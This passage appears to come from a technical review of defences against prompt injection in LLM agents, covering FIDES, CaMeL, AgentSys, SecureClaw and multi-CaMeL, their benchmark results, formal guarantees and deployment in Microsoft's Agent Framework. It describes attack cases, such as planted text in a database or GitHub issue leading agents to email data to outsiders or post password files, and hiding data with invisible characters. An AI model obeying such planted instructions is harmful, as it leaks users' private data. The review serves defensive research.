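Labels alone cut the success rate in the chat setting from 93.3% to 20.0%, because almost everything became untrusted after the first few tool calls. FIDES recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel, where the policies already permitted many tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES did better on the travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, completing 68% of them.

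The second column supports what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect of office assistants, since the correct tool calls depended on the data in only 5% of the office tasks. It doesn't support the same expectation for banking and chat, where such tasks make up more than 40%. The tests also left out the questions with restricted answers that FIDES offers for this kind of task.

### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

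AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent choose each call as it goes but keeps raw tool results out of its context. Before each call, the main agent declares which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent then reads the result and returns only a structured object. The worker can call further tools, but a second model, which never receives the tool results, first checks any call with side effects against the user's request and the list of earlier calls. If it rejects a call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text, and the worker tries again.

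One reason for this design is that planted text stays in an ordinary agent's context until the run ends. In undefended runs with four calls, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the planted text arrived in the first round, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

With GPT-4o mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of the AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. Using separate contexts without the checking and cleaning lowered the attack success rate to 2.19%, but also lowered task completion to 56.1%. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and about half as many as CaMeL.

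When another model repeatedly rewrote the attack texts, the attacks' success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in banking. These rates are low, but AgentSys has no guarantee like CaMeL's. A text field can carry an instruction back to the main agent, for example inside a name. The program at the boundary checks only that the object is valid JSON, not that it contains just the declared fields. The check on the workers' calls also relies on a language model, and the main agent's calls don't go through it.

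SecureClaw also keeps the ordinary loop of calls and results. It completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison. Under attack, it completed 356 of 629 tasks and CaMeL completed 195, though CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) claims that another system, RANDORI, reaches near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. These are the developers' own results on a well-known benchmark, so they need independent confirmation.

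### What exactly is guaranteed

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool results can fill in values and select among the plan's branches. CaMeL's interpreter also enforces policies on every call.

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that no tool call may pass secret data, or anything computed from it, to someone the labels exclude. Outsiders may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the assistant declines Dana's invitation only when the mailbox contains news of a merger, the refusal hints at the merger. The guarantee also doesn't cover clues from timing or the size of network traffic.

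Both guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain nothing hostile. A paragraph that the user copied from a website can break this assumption, and so can a dishonest calendar company.
- The labels are correct.
- The tools do what their descriptions promise and nothing else.
- The interpreter or runtime has no exploitable flaws of its own.
- The policies forbid everything the user would want them to forbid.

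With both guarantees, the agent can do the job wrong. The privileged model can misinterpret the request and write a program that passes every check but confirms the meeting with the wrong Dana.

### Documents that the agent is supposed to obey

Some users want a document to choose the actions. An AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most tasks like this because the file makes the context untrusted. In a test described in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL avoided this restriction when its policies were off. Its privileged model wrote a loop that read instructions from the file one at a time and called whichever tool each instruction named. The program counted as a fixed plan, but it could carry out any instruction in the file, and two attacks succeeded. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

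*The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently developed systems have trouble with nearly the same few cases, and concludes that these cases mark a limit of information-flow control itself. If the user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the agent can't determine from the document's origin which of those instructions the user would have approved.

### False data in a correct plan

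A fixed plan also doesn't ensure that the data it uses is true, which is why planning in advance did little against data injection in the tests by Choi and colleagues. A message forged to look like Dana's passes through the program above because it supplies the day the program needs.

The text of a message is similarly exposed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planted text could make the quarantined model hide private information in a draft reply, using invisible characters. The user would see a normal email to the right person. A policy can prevent this by requiring every tool argument to come from trusted data, but then the assistant can't put Dana's proposed time in the calendar.

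### Several agents with one guarantee each

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. They built a system of three CaMeL agents (a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent) and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

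The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra `send_email` call.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In an extension of AgentDojo to several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The failure was rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can try to trigger it deliberately. The experiments ran without any policies, and a rule against mailing applicants' data to outsiders might have stopped this leak. Multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness, though less with stronger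 models.

### Who writes the labels and policies

CaMeL and FIDES enforce rules that someone has to supply. To use Microsoft's open-source gateway for adding labels to existing tool servers, for example, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that works out the results' labels from those of the arguments, and write or choose a policy for the tool. This work would have to be repeated for every tool, from the four in an office assistant to the thousands of skills in a registry.

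Some servers already label each tool by whether it only reads data and whether it reaches the outside world. Microsoft suggests that the runtime could use these labels to allow tools that only read from a closed system, and to ask the user about destructive ones. This saves work, but the developer then also has to trust the server's labels.

### The properties of a full guarantee

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, which must produce a program that does what the source code says. They argue that an agent is secure only if four properties hold at once:

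| Property | Requirement | A violation by the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action goes back to an instruction from the user | It forwards mail because a stranger's email says so |
| Data-flow integrity | Data reaches only the places its origin and secrecy allow | Its reply to Dana's team contains a private message |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant additions to the data don't change its decisions | It treats a stranger's meeting as urgent because the email flatters the user |
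| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | The calendar tool secretly copies the address book |

They write the third property as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, J its decision, and δ any addition that doesn't change the correct answer. By this definition, a forged message from Dana also violates judgment integrity if it changes the booking, since it doesn't change when Dana really wants to meet.

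None of the eleven defences that Qu and colleagues assessed has all four properties. They give CaMeL full marks for the first two and none for the others. They based this assessment on how the systems work rather than on new attacks. The result with three CaMeL agents shows that the full marks apply to a single agent at most.

Judgment integrity is the hardest of the four to achieve. An agent can choose its tools without reading a stranger's text, but it can't compare three proposed times without reading them. Full tool integrity is also not yet achievable, because even a sandboxed malicious tool can misuse the access it needs for its job. Qu and colleagues accept that no current system can meet the full standard and propose it as a target for comparing defences. The standard covers attacks rather than ordinary errors, so an agent could meet it and still book the wrong day.

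### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers can switch on FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its worked example, an agent sorts public bug reports on GitHub, and one report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction and read the file, but the runtime blocks the comment because the file is labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data.

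By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and uses a quarantined model to process them. A developer can also have the runtime prompt the user to approve a blocked call, as in the example. The user can then override the rule, and a user who approves every call removes the protection.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and on labels in GitHub's Model Context Protocol server. The labels are meant to prevent the attack in which text in a public issue makes an agent publish private code. So far, Copilot CLI has policies only for selected tools from that server. The server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, which is a simplification, because an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into one.

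Agent Framework treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a mail tool that the developer forgot to label would have no protection. Microsoft is considering the opposite default. That would be safer but would block more legitimate calls, because one untrusted result makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that result from the context.
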